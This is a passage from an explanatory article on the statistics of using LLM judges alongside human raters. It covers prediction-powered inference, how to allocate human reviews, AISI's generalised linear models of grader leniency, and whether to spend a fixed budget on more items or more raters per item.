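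Kim is more optimistic, concluding that a judge doesn't need high agreement to be useful because even a weak one slightly reduces the number of reviews needed. That is true if the researcher uses the judge's ratings as evidence about people's ratings. Kim also describes a simpler method, which replaces the missing human rating with the judge's. With that method, a weak judge can make the estimate worse.

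Putting a larger share of human reviews where the judge is weak reduces the total needed. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of a kind the judge rates well ($R^2$ = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it rates badly (0.3). The best way to match the precision of 200 human reviews is to have people review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. An even split would take about 101 by the same formula, so the gain is small. A badly chosen split can take far more, such as 195 reviews if people review 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second.

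The plan depends on the accuracy of the $R^2$ estimate, which has to come from a pilot study. With 40 pilot items, a measured correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.77, so the floor for matching 200 reviews could be anywhere from 82 to 175. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value, which seems wise because too high a value will leave the study with too few human reviews.

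Kim also treats the human rating as correct and assumes one rater per output. If raters disagree, the noise in their ratings lowers the correlation, so the judge will seem to save less effort than it could with a better panel.

### Modelling all the graders at once

From a single correction, the shop can learn that its judge is 8 points too generous but not where the generosity comes from. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has a method meant to find the source. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends putting human and automated grades into one statistical model that estimates both how good the tested systems are and how reliable the graders are.

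The method uses generalised linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. For pass-or-fail grades of two chatbots, a simple one might be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{judge} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{chatbot B} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{judge} \times \text{chatbot B})$$

where $p$ is the probability of a pass, "judge" is 1 for a grade from the LLM judge and 0 for one from a person, and "chatbot B" is 1 for answers from chatbot B and 0 for answers from chatbot A. Then $\beta_2$ is the difference between the chatbots according to people, $\beta_1$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_3$ is any extra leniency towards chatbot B. If people pass 60% of each chatbot's answers, and the judge passes 60% of A's and 75% of B's, then $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are zero and $\beta_3$ is positive.

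That last term could help test, for example, whether Bloom's Claude judge favoured Claude models. Researchers can also add other factors, such as answer length, and adapt the model to handle scores or error counts.

AISI uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each term and their probabilities. With only a few human grades, the range for $\beta_3$ will be wide, so a reader can see that there isn't enough data to tell whether the judge has a favourite.

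The drawback of this flexibility is that a generalised linear model can find only the patterns the analyst thought to include. If the judge favours confident answers and the model has no term for confidence, the model may attribute the effect to whichever chatbot sounds more confident. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, gives a sound overall rate whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes, as long as people rate a random sample.

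### More items or more raters

Somebody who can pay for 600 ratings could have one person rate each of 600 items, or three people rate each of 200. Direct research on this choice for LLM judges seems thin, but a simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose half of the answers deserve a pass, and each rater independently gives the verdict that most people would give 80% of the time. Two judges do so 90% and 80% of the time, and the study tries to measure the 10-point gap between them by comparing each with the panel's majority:

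| Use of 600 ratings | Margin of error on the pass rate | Measured gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, one rater each | ±4.0 points | 6.0 ± 4.1 points |
| 200 items, three raters each | ±5.2 points | 7.9 ± 7.0 points |
| 120 items, five raters each | ±6.2 points | 8.8 ± 9.0 points |

Rating more items makes the pass rate more precise than adding raters per item, because a second opinion on the same answer adds less information than an opinion on a new one. It also makes it easier to tell which of two judges is ahead. Single ratings are noisy and shrink the measured gap between the judges from 10 points to 6, but with 600 items, even a 6-point gap is clearly above zero. With five raters per item, the measured gap is closer to the truth but too uncertain to show which judge is ahead.

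With one rater per item, however, a study can't measure agreement between human raters, so nobody can tell whether a judge that matches the labels 74% of the time is poor or about as good as the labels allow. It also can't use either version of the alternative annotator test, which in practice needs three ratings per item. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that three raters per item was the most efficient panel size and that larger panels brought only modest gains. Tasks with few ratings per item, or with only two possible labels, needed more items. The simulations varied the number of items and the number of raters separately, so they don't show how best to divide a fixed budget between the two.

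The balance also shifts toward more raters when items are scarce. A hospital that has only 80 suitable cases and can't get more can improve the labels only by adding raters.

A mixed design reduces the trade-off between the number of items and the number of raters per item. With the same 600 ratings, 360 items could have one rater each, and another 60, chosen at random, could have four each. The margin of error on the pass rate would be about 4.5 points, half a point more than if every item had a single rating. The 60 items would provide a rough estimate of agreement between human raters and a held-out baseline with four raters, the fewest that He and colleagues consider effective.
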